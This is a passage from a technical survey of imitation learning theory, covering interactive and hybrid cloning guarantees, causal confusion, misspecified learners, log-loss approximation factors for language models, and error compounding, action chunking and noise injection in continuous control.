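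The theorem does not cover these experiments, because the robots have continuous actions and the learner was a neural network trained to approximately minimise the log loss. Stagger also updates its policy after every label, whereas cloning trains only once, and the comparison does not include this extra computation.

### Starting from recorded demonstrations

Many projects already have some demonstrations before any querying begins. Li and Zhang's hybrid method, Warm-Stagger, first discards every policy that disagrees with a recorded action, then runs Stagger on the rest. With n demonstrations and N queries, its gap is at most of order

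min{ R log(|Π̃|/δ)/n, μH log(|Π_0|/δ)/N }

Here Π_0 is the set of policies left after the first stage. Π̃ is the larger class formed by choosing a policy from Π separately at each step, as the learner does when it makes a fresh draw each time.

Li and Zhang describe this guarantee as not much worse than that of either data source alone, which is true of the second term. In the first term, however, log|Π̃| can be as large as H log|Π|, so for dense rewards the poster for *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* lists that term as H² log|Π|/n, compared with H log|Π|/n for plain cloning. Li and Zhang conjecture that the extra factor of H is unnecessary.

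They also construct a problem where the combination is far better than either source. A walker on a cliff edge must take the right action in each of many edge states, and any other action is fatal. Occasionally the walker moves onto a safe slope, which has many more states. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, from which one particular action returns to the edge. The expert never visits the rest area, and there are too many actions to find the right one by guessing.

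- Cloning learns the edge quickly, but needs a great many demonstrations to cover the slope. Until then it gets stuck in the rest area.
- Stagger falls off the edge almost at once in its early episodes, so most of its queries concern a state where nothing matters.
- Warm-Stagger learns the edge from a few demonstrations, then reaches the rest area and asks how to leave it.

For a task with 1,000 steps, 200 edge states, 32,000 slope states and at least 10,000 actions, Li and Zhang's bounds imply that Warm-Stagger matches the expert with probability at least one half after two demonstrations and three queries. Cloning with fewer than 200 demonstrations and Stagger with 16,000 queries each lose at least half the reward with probability at least one half. These figures assume that a learner guesses at random in any state without a label.

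A smaller simulation, with 100 steps and 1,000 slope states, showed the same pattern with less extreme numbers. Cloning still did badly even after its data covered 80% of the slope. Warm-Stagger clearly outperformed both alternatives when it started with 800 recorded actions, but with only 200 it first had to learn more of the edge.

On the simulated robots, the benefit of combining the two sources depended on C, the cost of a query. At C = 1, Warm-Stagger performed about as well as Stagger, and better on Ant. At C = 2, it outperformed both alternatives when a suitable share of its labels came from demonstrations. Li and Zhang tried shares of one eighth, one quarter and one half. A user would have to choose the share in advance, so the best of the three results somewhat overstates the advantage.

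### Which accounting fits which expert

Measuring the expert's effort by the number of labels suits a human annotator who works through stored camera images, because the work grows with the number of images. Consecutive images from one drive often need the same label, so it makes sense to spread the labels over many episodes. C may still be well above 1, since the annotator must work out each situation without having driven up to it. Li and Zhang also mention that labels given after the event can be inconsistent.

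When a driver must complete a route, most of the effort goes into the trip itself, and recording one more action along the way adds almost none. If getting the driver's answer in one chosen situation takes as much effort as a whole trip, then C = H, and with dense rewards Stagger has the better guarantee only if μ is below 1. Drivers who take over when the car goes wrong are an intermediate case. Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of corrections may take less effort than a separate query for each state in it, but their model does not include this.

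Their model also assigns no cost to the learner's own episodes. Stagger runs a full episode for each label, so the 807 queries on the kerbed road require about 80,000 steps of driving by partly trained policies. This hardly matters in a simulator, but with a real car the driving could cost more than the labels.

If the expert is a language model, C can be below 1. A transformer can compute its next-token probabilities at every position of a finished text in parallel, but it must generate its own text one token at a time. Labelling a student's whole answer may therefore take less time than producing a demonstration of the same length, and there is little reason to label only one token of it. It is then natural to count expert labels by whole trajectories, and by that count Tragger and cloning have guarantees of the same order.

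The experiments in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* are consistent with this. When the student could represent the expert, ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's outputs fully recovered the expert's performance. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model labels the student's own text, brought no further gain.

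## Learners that cannot represent the expert, 2019–2025

The guarantees for log-loss cloning assume that the policy class contains the expert, and in practice it often doesn't. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from robotics. A self-driving car may be unable to recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction. Engineers often train walking robots to copy an expert program that uses information available only in simulation. A humanoid robot cannot reproduce every human movement because its body is different, and even two robots of the same model differ because of wear and manufacturing imperfections.

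A learner without memory has a similar problem when it copies an expert with memory. Suppose a driver goes straight on at one junction and turns at a second that looks identical. A clone whose only input is the current image must treat both alike. If it reproduces the recorded frequencies, it turns with probability 0.5 at each and completes the route a quarter of the time. Language models can be misspecified because of their size, for example when a small model learns from the output of a much larger one. More demonstrations do not remove any of these errors.

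### How extra information can make a clone worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road. The other also sees the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the second drives badly because it has learned to brake when the indicator is on. This is called causal confusion because the clone treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

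A small calculation shows that this can happen even with unlimited data. Suppose a driver must brake when a traffic light is red and drive on when it is green. The light changes with probability 0.05 at each of 100 steps, whatever the car does. The learner's camera misreads the colour 10% of the time, and its dashboard shows the previous action. We start the clone with the correct action and count its wrong actions.

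| Rule | Mistakes on the driver's recordings | Mistakes when the rule drives |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the camera | 10 | 10 |
| Repeat the previous action | 5 | 45 |

When the camera and the dashboard indicate different actions in the recordings, the dashboard is correct 68% of the time. The dashboard shows the previous action, so the best deterministic prediction from the two inputs is always to repeat that action. But a clone that does this never changes its action, so it is soon wrong about half the time. Covering the dashboard would reduce its mistakes from 45 to 10.

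De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the learner's input. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when it played. They also point to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which compared clones with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| | With history | Without history |
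|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on held-out data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but every measure of driving favours the clone that predicted less well.

They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then try different subsets to see which earns the most reward. On the two control tasks, tens of trial episodes closed most of the gap, whereas GAIL needed about 1,500 on one of them. This method requires a reward signal. A second version queries the expert in states where the differently masked policies disagree. It needed far fewer queries than DAgger on the control tasks but was ineffective on the Atari games.

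Later work seeks remedies that need neither. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses learners that infer the previous action from past observations and repeat it. Its method uses only the recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) discourages the clone from relying on irrelevant parts of the image by using data on where human demonstrators looked.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that clones can wrongly copy the previous action but dispute de Haan and colleagues' explanation. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the learner could observe every relevant variable, so cloning would find the right rule given enough data and demonstrations that covered all combinations of inputs. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to limited data or misspecification. In the traffic-light example, a clone with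 a perfect camera could follow the light without mistakes, so copying the previous action would not improve its predictions. De Haan and colleagues' results partly support this view, since more demonstrations closed the performance gap on some tasks.

The two sides agree that cloning can fail because of a hidden cause, even with unlimited data. The unreliable camera is an example, because the true colour of the light determines both the driver's previous action and the next one, and the learner cannot see that colour reliably.

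### The three regimes

Spencer and colleagues classify imitation problems by whether the learner's policy class contains the expert and whether the demonstrations cover the states the learner will visit. Let κ be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. The table gives the reward lost by a clone with error ε on the expert's states, assuming unlimited data.

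| Regime | Expert in the class | Demonstrations cover the learner's states | Bound on cloning's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Zero, because ε can reach zero |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, so κ is finite | The smaller of κμHε and H²ε |
| Hard | No | No | H²ε |

The Goldilocks bound follows from the recovery bound, because the clone's error on its own states is at most κε. In the traffic-light example, the previous action is wrong for the current colour in 5% of the driver's steps and 45% of the clone's, so κ is about 9. One wrong action adds one mistake, so μ = 1. The bound is 9 × 1 × 100 × 0.05 = 45, which equals the number of mistakes the clone makes.

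In this regime, a learner with a simulator can improve without querying the expert again. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, runs the clone in simulation to find which states it visits. It then gives more weight to recorded examples from states that the clone visits more often than the expert does. In the traffic-light example, recorded steps where the previous action is wrong for the current colour count about nine times as much as before. On the reweighted data, repeating the previous action has an error of 45% and following the camera has an error of 10%, so the learner switches to the camera.

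The accompanying bound is μH(ε + γ), where γ is the error in estimating the weights. It looks like DAgger's, but ε is now the error on the reweighted data, which can be much larger than the original error. For example, if the clone on the gusty kerbed road has a camera that cannot distinguish the edge from the centre, reweighting would not help, because always holding would still be the best policy in its class.

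The hard regime has no recorded examples to reweight, and Spencer and colleagues conclude that only further access to the expert can prevent quadratic growth in the worst case.

They also found that common benchmarks belong to the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 5,349 to the expert's 5,496 on Walker2d, and 4,605 to the expert's 4,487 on HalfCheetah. The largest shortfall was on Ant, at 3,353 to 4,186, but scores varied widely. Good results on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that a method can cope with compounding errors, and cloning already did too well on them for ALICE to show an improvement.

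Spencer and colleagues add that better optimisation or a different network usually fixed the poor cloning results other researchers had reported. Cloning still did badly on Walker in Li and colleagues' 2025 comparison, so a benchmark's difficulty depends partly on how experimenters train the clone. Spencer and colleagues instead propose a benchmark in which the learner cannot represent the expert but the demonstrations cover enough states to make the task solvable.

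When some mistakes are unavoidable, the learner must find out which ones do the least harm. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study adversarial methods that save practice time by starting episodes in states from the demonstrations. A learner less capable than the expert may then practise from states it could never reach by itself, such as the midpoint of a backflip. They prove that adding starting states from other data, such as recordings of less skilled robots, helps to the extent that the added states cover those visited by the best policy the learner can execute.

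### Do errors in generated text compound exponentially?

In next-token prediction, a form of behaviour cloning, each token permanently changes the state, so a model that writes a wrong token can never return to the state it would otherwise have reached. The model is trained only on text written by others but in use continues its own, a mismatch known as exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies Ross and Bagnell's analysis to this setting. If the average error per token is ε, the total error over H tokens lies between Hε, if errors do not accumulate, and H²ε.

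The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that the problem is far worse. In slides that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes, each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of H tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^H

For e = 0.01, this is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. The slide states that the formula assumes independent errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The formula also assumes that no later token can repair a mistake. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether these two assumptions hold for real systems, particularly those where a checking program guides the model.

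Without independence, the error rate per token says little about whole answers, because the errors may cluster in a few of them.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, but concentration alone barely changes the chance that an answer is correct. If 20 of 1,000 tokens each have a 1% error rate and the rest have none, the answer is correct 82% of the time, as it would be if the same average error rate were spread evenly over all the tokens. The more important assumption is that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, so the average error rate falls as answers get longer. The realizable log-loss bound supports a similar conclusion, because it limits the chance that an answer contains an error, whatever the answer's length.

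The possibility of repair matters even more. Suppose that at each token, a correct text goes wrong with probability 0.01 and a wrong one recovers with probability 0.1. The chance that the text is wrong at the end never exceeds about 9%, however long it is. Whether a repair counts depends on the task. A model that corrects its arithmetic halfway through can still give the right final answer, but its text still contains the error.

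*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models the damage from an error as proportional to how strongly later tokens depend on it. It predicts that code, whose dependencies it assumes are mostly local, should be more robust than poetry, where an early error can affect the whole work. Even for local dependencies, the guarantee only limits the loss to a constant factor per unit of length, which still allows exponential decay.

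LeCun's formula therefore does not show that a model must fail on long texts, but the realizable bound does not rule out such failure when the model cannot represent the source of its training text.

### The approximation factor

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues ask how much worse the learned policy can be than the best policy in a misspecified class. They measure error by D²(π), the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories of π and those of the expert. The approximation factor C is the multiplier in a guarantee of the form

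D²(π̂) ≤ C · min over π in Π of D²(π) + statistical error

where the statistical error goes to zero as n grows. In a realizable problem the minimum is zero, so C has no effect. If C grows with H, a class that is almost good enough can still produce a poor policy on long tasks.

One of their constructions shows how this happens with log loss. Suppose the expert has one answer to each prompt, 100 tokens long, and the class contains two models. Both are perfect on ordinary prompts. Model A fails on a type of prompt that makes up 0.01% of the total, giving the correct token a probability of 0.1 at every step. Model B fails on a different type that makes up 2.3%, giving the correct first token a probability of 0.8 but predicting the remaining tokens perfectly.

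| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on an affected answer | 230 | 0.22 |
| Average log loss over all answers | 0.023 | 0.0051 |
| Wrong answers | 0.01% | 0.46% |
| D² | 0.0002 | 0.0049 |

Log loss selects model B, even with unlimited data, although B gives 46 times as many wrong answers. Model A's loss is high because each of the 100 tokens in a failed answer adds 2.3, although the whole answer counts as only one error. For longer answers, the construction makes B's difficult prompts more common in proportion to the answer length H. At 1,000 tokens, B gets 4.6% of answers wrong, while A still gets 0.01% wrong. B still has the lower log loss, because A's loss on a failed answer also grows in proportion to H. So if the best model has a squared distance of ε², log loss can select one with a squared distance of order ε²H.

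C has no upper limit if the class contains models that give some tokens a probability of zero. A single such token in the data makes a model's log loss infinite, however good the model is otherwise.

### Other ways to measure closeness

Horizon-free rates return if some policy in the class is close to the expert in a stricter sense. The χ² divergence is

χ²(π) = Σ_τ P^E(τ)² / P^π(τ) − 1

Foster and colleagues proved that log-loss cloning achieves a D² of at most order log(|Π|/δ)/n plus the smallest χ² in the class, with no factor of H. Requiring a small χ² is a strong condition because P^E(τ)/P^π(τ) is a product of H ratios, one for each step. Model A's ratio is 10 at each of 100 steps on its rare prompts, so its χ² is about 10^96. Model B's χ² is 0.006. The guarantee therefore holds in the example, but only because B is the better model when measured by χ². A policy that never does something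 the expert occasionally does has an infinite χ², even if the two almost always agree.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of H is an artefact of the Hellinger distance. They measure error by the KL divergence, the average of log(P^E(τ)/P^π(τ)) over the expert's trajectories, and assume that this log ratio is bounded at each step. They prove that log-loss training then has an approximation factor as close to 1 as desired, but the statistical error is of order H log|Π|/n, even with shared parameters.

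This is an advantage for anyone who wants a low KL divergence, since more data reduce the statistical error but not the approximation error. But minimising expected log loss is the same as minimising KL divergence, so log loss is bound to do well by that measure. In the two-model example, the KL divergences equal the average log losses, so B again scores better than A. The factor of H is therefore a disadvantage for a user who wants correct answers.

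### What better algorithms can achieve

A different selection rule can find model A. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt the ρ-estimator, which the statisticians Baraud and Birgé developed for misspecified problems. For each demonstration, let r be the probability of the trajectory under one policy divided by its probability under a rival. The unknown transition probabilities cancel. The estimator then computes

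g(r) = (1 − √r) / (1 + √r)

which always lies between −1 and 1, and adds up the results over the demonstrations. It selects the policy whose largest total against any rival is smallest. In the example, each of A's failures counts 1 against it, and each of B's difficult prompts counts 0.056 in A's favour. Those prompts are 230 times as common, so A wins.

The ρ-estimator achieves a C that does not depend on H, using only recorded demonstrations, although the constant in the proof is 68. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove a comparable result with a factor of 3, measured by how often policies visit each state and take each action, but their method needs to know the dynamics. Neither method is practical for large models. The ρ-estimator has to solve a minimisation and a maximisation over policies at once, and each comparison involves the probability of a whole trajectory.

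Log loss is much easier to minimise, and Rohatgi and colleagues show how to limit the damage. If no policy in the class gives any action a probability more than W times smaller than the expert's, then C is of order (H log W)/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Two changes improve this:

- To remove the 1/δ, train several clones on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator to choose among them. With only a few candidates, this is cheap.
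- To remove W, mix a small share λ of the expert's probability into the learner's, and minimise the sum of −log[(1 − λ)π_h(a_h | s_h) + λπ^E_h(a_h | s_h)]. A single action can then add no more than log(1/λ) to the loss relative to the expert's. This works only if the learner can see the expert's probabilities, as when one language model learns from another.

The resulting C is of order H, apart from logarithms. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each step can do better in general. Their lower bound covers any learner that chooses its rule for step h using only the expert's rules up to that step and its own earlier choices. This class includes forward training, which queries the expert, but not every interactive method. They leave open whether other interactive methods could avoid the factor of H.

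The lower bound has two further limits. It uses a class with separate parameters at each step, whereas most neural policies share parameters across steps. Also, the best policy in the construction has a D² of only 2^(−H), or about 10^(−30) for H = 100, so multiplying it by 100 has no practical effect. The two-model example is better evidence of a practical problem, but it applies only to log loss.

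Another kind of efficient algorithm might still achieve a small C. Rohatgi and colleagues study this question for autoregressive linear models, which give each token a probability proportional to the exponential of a linear function of fixed text features. This is like training only the last layer of a language model. Log loss is convex for these models, so an algorithm can achieve a C of order H in polynomial time.

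Much smaller factors are out of reach if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The assumption concerns a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of bits, and you see many random strings, each with a report of whether the chosen positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Some reports are false, and the task is to detect the hidden pattern. If this is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a C of

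e^((log H)^(1−c))

for any fixed c above zero, when there are at least H features. This expression grows more slowly than any power of H, so the result rules out a constant C but not, for example, √H. It applies even to learners that may return policies outside the class, but not to learners that can see the expert's probabilities.

Between these limits, a learner can reduce C by using more computation. For a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues divide the text into blocks of K tokens and learn each block as a unit with a modified ρ-estimator, which lowers C to order H/K. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K but rises steeply with K. Choosing K = H^(1/3) gives C of order H^(2/3) and a running time of roughly e^(H^(2/3)). If the constants are one and H = 1,000, C falls from 1,000 to 100, but the computation takes about 10^43 steps.

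## Continuous actions and exponential error growth, 2022–2026

A steering angle or motor torque can take any value in a range, and a learner almost never reproduces the expert's value exactly. If the expert turns the wheel by 3 degrees and the clone by 3.001, the 0-1 loss counts a full error. The total variation and Hellinger distances are also at their maximum, so they would be no larger if the clone had steered hard in the opposite direction. The Hellinger distance was also at its maximum for the Walker2d clones.

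*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, gives an example in which more data do not reduce the expected 0-1 loss. The expert's action is an unknown function, with slope at most 1, of a single number between 0 and 1. After n exact examples, a learner can predict the action to within about 1/n, but its expected 0-1 loss is still 1, because between the recorded points the function could take any value in an interval, and the chance of picking exactly the right one is zero. With ε = 1, the bound H²ε allows the learner to lose all the reward.

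The obvious alternative is to measure the numerical size of the error. This works if a small change in an action has only a small effect on later reward. Suppose that changing one action by a small amount, with the learner in control afterwards, changes the expected remaining reward by at most L times that amount. Then

J(π^E) − J(π̂) ≤ L · Σ_h E^E | π̂(s_h) − π^E(s_h) |

where the average is over the expert's states. L resembles the recovery cost μ, except that the learner has to recover by itself instead of handing over to the expert. Its size depends on what the learner and the physical system together do to a small deviation.

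### Stable and unstable systems

Suppose that, after the driver's corrections, a car's distance from the lane centre is multiplied at each step by 0.9 in one case and by 1.1 in another. The table shows the effect of one-millimetre errors over 100 steps in each case.

| | Factor 0.9 | Factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One error at the start | 0.00003 mm | 13.8 m |
| A new error at every step | 10 mm | 138 m |

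Control theorists call the first system stable and the second unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability, which compares two runs with different starting states and different actions:

|x_(t+1) − x'_(t+1)| ≤ Cρ^t |x_1 − x'_1| + C Σ_(k≤t) ρ^(t−k) |u_k − u'_k|

Here x is the state, u is the action, ρ is below 1, and C is at least 1. The effect of any difference can grow at first if C is above 1, but it eventually shrinks by a factor of ρ per step. A system is open-loop stable if this holds when the actions are fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable under a policy if the same holds when the policy chooses the actions and u stands for disturbances added to them.

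If the system is closed-loop stable under the learner's policy, L is at most C(2 + L_π)/(1 − ρ), where L_π is the steepest slope of that policy. This bound does not depend on the horizon. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L_π = 1, the bound is 30, so a learner that makes an error of 0.001 at each of 100 steps loses at most 3 points.

A clone can be unstable even when the system and the expert are both stable. Suppose a car drifts back towards the centre without steering, so that its offset x shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step. The expert stays in the centre and never steers. A clone that has learned to steer by 0.2x matches every demonstration, because x is always zero there. Off the centre, its steering raises the factor to 1.1, so the offset grows exponentially.

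Researchers began using this kind of stability to study imitation in 2022. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) note in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that the early algorithms needed information that demonstrations do not normally supply, such as how the expert's action changes with the state.

### Two systems that produce the same demonstrations

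The clone in the last example could have stayed safe by never steering. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem in which no smooth policy is both safe and faithful to the demonstrations. The state has two parts, x and y, and the driver adds an action to each, u and v. The learner does not know which of two systems it faces. For one choice of their parameters, the systems and experts are:

| | System A | System B |
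|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.95x + 0.3y + u |
| Next y | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | 0.6y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Expert's v | 0.3x | 0 |

Both systems are stable without any action, and each is stable under its own expert, which brings x to zero in one step. Suppose the demonstrations start with x = 0. In both systems x then stays at zero, y shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per step, and the expert plays u = −0.3y and v = 0. The learner could not tell which system it faces, even from unlimited demonstrations of this kind.

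A smooth learner that copies these actions must still respond to x, say with u = ax − 0.3y. Each step then multiplies a small deviation in x by 1.2 + a in system A and by a − 0.95 in system B. A is stable only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a stabilises both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the deviation 7.5% larger at every step in either system, or about 1,400 times larger over 100 steps.

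Both systems would stay stable if the learner did nothing, but its actions would then differ from the expert's in the demonstrated states. In A, the links between x and y limit the growth of x. A learner that copies the expert's −0.3y removes one of those links without having learned what else the expert does to control x.

The last part of the construction produces the learner's first deviation. In half the episodes, the starting state lies in a separate region, where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state and brings it exactly to zero. After n demonstrations the learner can estimate this function only to within an error ε_n, so it misses zero by about ε_n in the x direction.

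For one of the problems in this family, the learner's loss is then at least of order

min{ 1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML_π²) }

where M limits the curvature of its policy. Simchowitz and colleagues write such growth as exp(Ω(H)), meaning that it is at least exponential in some constant multiple of H. The supervised problem is easy by comparison, since some learner achieves an error of order ε_n on the expert's states. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If ε_n shrinks like 1/√n, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps therefore requires about 17,000 times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee, as long as the loss is below the cap.

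The bound covers behaviour cloning and any other method that learns only from the demonstrations, even if it is given the reward. It does not cover learners that are given the dynamics, because these can be limited to policies that keep the system stable. The bound is also a worst case, and does not show how often real robots resemble this pair of systems.

### Policies that escape the bound

The theorem assumes that the learner's policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same random variation in every state. A one-dimensional problem shows why each assumption matters. Let the next state be either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, with the sign unknown. A smooth policy behaves like u = kx near zero, and for any k the deviation grows by at least 10% per step under one of the signs. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways round this:

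- Play −1.1x and 1.1x on alternate steps. One of the two cancels the deviation exactly, so the state reaches zero within two steps. A policy with memory can also work out the sign from the first transition.
- Choose between −1.1x and 1.1x at random. Each step has a one-in-two chance of reaching zero for good, and otherwise multiplies the deviation by 2.2. After ten steps, a deviation of 0.001 has disappeared with probability 1,023/1,024, and has grown to 2.7 otherwise.
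- Switch abruptly between the two actions as x gets closer to zero.

The random strategy suggests why diffusion policies might help. These policies turn random numbers into an action by removing noise in stages, so the amount and shape of their randomness can depend on the state. Engineers usually justify diffusion policies by the variety of human demonstrations, but the argument from the random strategy applies even if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error still grows exponentially for a broad class of smooth random policies, but the growth can stop at a much lower level.

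On the hard problem, with plain behaviour cloning, the policy's error when run rose during training while the validation loss fell. Diffusion policies did better, and executing several actions at a time prevented the error from growing exponentially. Purely random actions beat every learned policy, because their effects gradually fade in a stable system.

None of these ways to avoid exponential error growth is enough in general if the system is unstable without the expert's corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that every learner that has only demonstrations, regardless of how it uses memory or randomness, can then incur a loss of order 2^H·ε_n, up to a constant cap. At this rate, an initial error of one in a million grows to order one after 20 steps. The construction needs a state with at least 30 dimensions for H = 20 and 43 for H = 100, and one-dimensional unstable systems can still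 be easy to imitate.

More varied demonstrations can prevent exponential error growth. If the expert keeps the system stable and the states it visits are spread smoothly in every direction, a smooth clone with a low enough training error has a loss that grows only linearly with the horizon. In the two-system example, demonstrations with x slightly above or below zero would have shown how the expert responds to x. The requirement that states vary in every direction is strong, because a skilled expert may remove all variation in the directions where the learner needs it.

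### Executing several actions at a time

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict several actions and execute them all before observing the state again. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents exponential error growth under certain conditions, mainly that the system is open-loop stable. In such a system, any deviation shrinks while a chunk is being executed, and the policy can react badly only at the start of each chunk.

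For example, suppose the clone that steers by 0.2x plans each chunk by simulating the car with a wrong model, in which the offset is multiplied by 0.6 at each step without steering. In this model, the clone's steering raises the factor to 0.8, so it plans the actions 0.2x, 0.16x, 0.128x and so on. Over a chunk of ℓ steps, the real offset is multiplied by 3 × 0.9^ℓ − 2 × 0.8^ℓ.

| Actions per chunk | Factor for one chunk | An error of 1 mm after 80 steps |
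|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 2 m |
| 4 | 1.15 | 16 mm |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.6 mm |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.03 mm |

The theorem also allows the policy's model of the system to be wrong, provided that the policy keeps the modelled system stable. If the chunk length exceeds log(c)/log(1/ρ), where c depends on C and L_π but not on the horizon, the total squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is at most a constant times the squared prediction error on the expert's states. A policy that predicts a long chunk but executes only the first action before predicting again still behaves like the first row of the table.

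Zhang and colleagues tested this on a six-dimensional version of system A, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. They trained networks to predict chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 actions, and all reached a training error of at most one in a million. When the policies were run, the error still grew exponentially if they observed the state too often, and longer chunks reduced the error. These networks contained no model of the system, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

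They also used a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The networks learned from 100 demonstrations and predicted 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions at a time. Executing a few actions at a time instead of one raised the success rate sharply, however many actions the network predicted. The success rate fell again for the longest chunks. Executing 32 actions left the robot without new observations for about a second and a half.

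Robot arms are often closer to open-loop stable than their motors alone would be, because the learned policy sends target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them, correcting small deviations. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller in these experiments, and chunking made its performance much worse.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, and the expert's next actions show how to return. Pomerleau's shifted camera images had the same purpose, but here the corrections come from the expert. Unlike DAgger, this method does not require the expert to label states that the learner visits.

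If half the demonstrations are clean and half have noise of size σ, the total squared deviation when the learned policy runs is at most of order H/σ² times the squared prediction error on the combined data. This bound holds if the expert keeps the system stable, the policies and dynamics are smooth, and σ is below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. Under further conditions on the errors, the factor of H applies only to a term that becomes negligible as the prediction error falls.

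The noise does not have to explore every direction, because it enters the system through the actions, just as a clone's errors do. It therefore moves the state furthest in the directions where those errors would grow most, and these directions receive the most data. In directions where the noise barely moves the state, the clone's errors also do little damage.

The clean demonstrations are also necessary. Suppose the state has 100 dimensions and the expert always returns it to zero in one step. Noise of size σ nearly always leaves the state at a distance of about σ from zero, so the noisy demonstrations almost never show what the expert does at zero. A clone can be wrong there by an amount of order σ² and still fit all the noisy data, but a single clean demonstration would reveal the mistake.

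In experiments with 300-step episodes, the noise on HalfCheetah reached about 0.4 for each action on a scale from −1 to 1. Large noise improved the clones, which performed about as well as those trained with DAgger or DART, both of which collected data in five rounds. DART adapts the noise to the learner's errors. But recording the noisy actions as labels ruined performance.

On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, noise injection was more reliable than either method, but the expert sometimes fell. Zhang and colleagues set the highest noise level so that these falls reduced the number of recorded steps by about 20%. Such falls would be a serious drawback on a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks.

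### Dividing actions into bins

Robot models based on language-model architectures often use quantization, which divides the range of possible actions into a finite number of bins, and predict the bin as a token. This makes log loss useful again, because a learner can give the correct bin a probability close to 1. However, the robot executes one standard action for each bin, which differs slightly from the expert's action, and more demonstrations do not reduce that difference.

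For example, 256 equal bins between −1 and 1 give a rounding error of at most 0.004. If the system multiplies deviations by 0.9 per step, the total deviation never exceeds 0.04. If the factor is 1.1, it can exceed 500 over 100 steps. Doubling the number of bins halves the rounding error, but the total deviation can still reach the same size about seven steps later.

In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie prove that log-loss cloning with quantized actions achieves the best possible rate in the number of demonstrations, and that the rounding error adds a loss that grows only polynomially with the horizon. The proof requires stable dynamics and a form of smoothness in which the quantized policy, with high probability, chooses the same action in two nearby states, or at least actions that differ by less than a small threshold. Limiting the policy's slope is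 not enough, because the error can still grow exponentially.

The choice of bins also matters. Equal-sized bins limit the rounding error for every action. A quantizer learned from data may have a small average error on the demonstrations and still violate the smoothness condition, which can cause a large loss when the policy is run. Cao and Xie also propose an addition based on a model of the dynamics, which removes the smoothness requirement and improves the dependence on the horizon.

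### Does chunking help robots by limiting compounding error?

Chunking could also help a learner with little memory to copy an expert who relies on memory. For example, the last two frames of a pause don't show when the pause should end, so a clone that receives only those frames might wait indefinitely. If it predicts and executes a long chunk, it can carry out the end of the pause and the next movement together.

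Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation with diffusion policies that took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions. On four simulated tasks with human demonstrations, executing an intermediate number of the predicted actions worked best. When the demonstrations came from programs whose actions depended only on the visible state, executing one action worked best on every task. On a furniture-assembly task, adding pauses and hidden plans to the program's behaviour made longer chunks better again.

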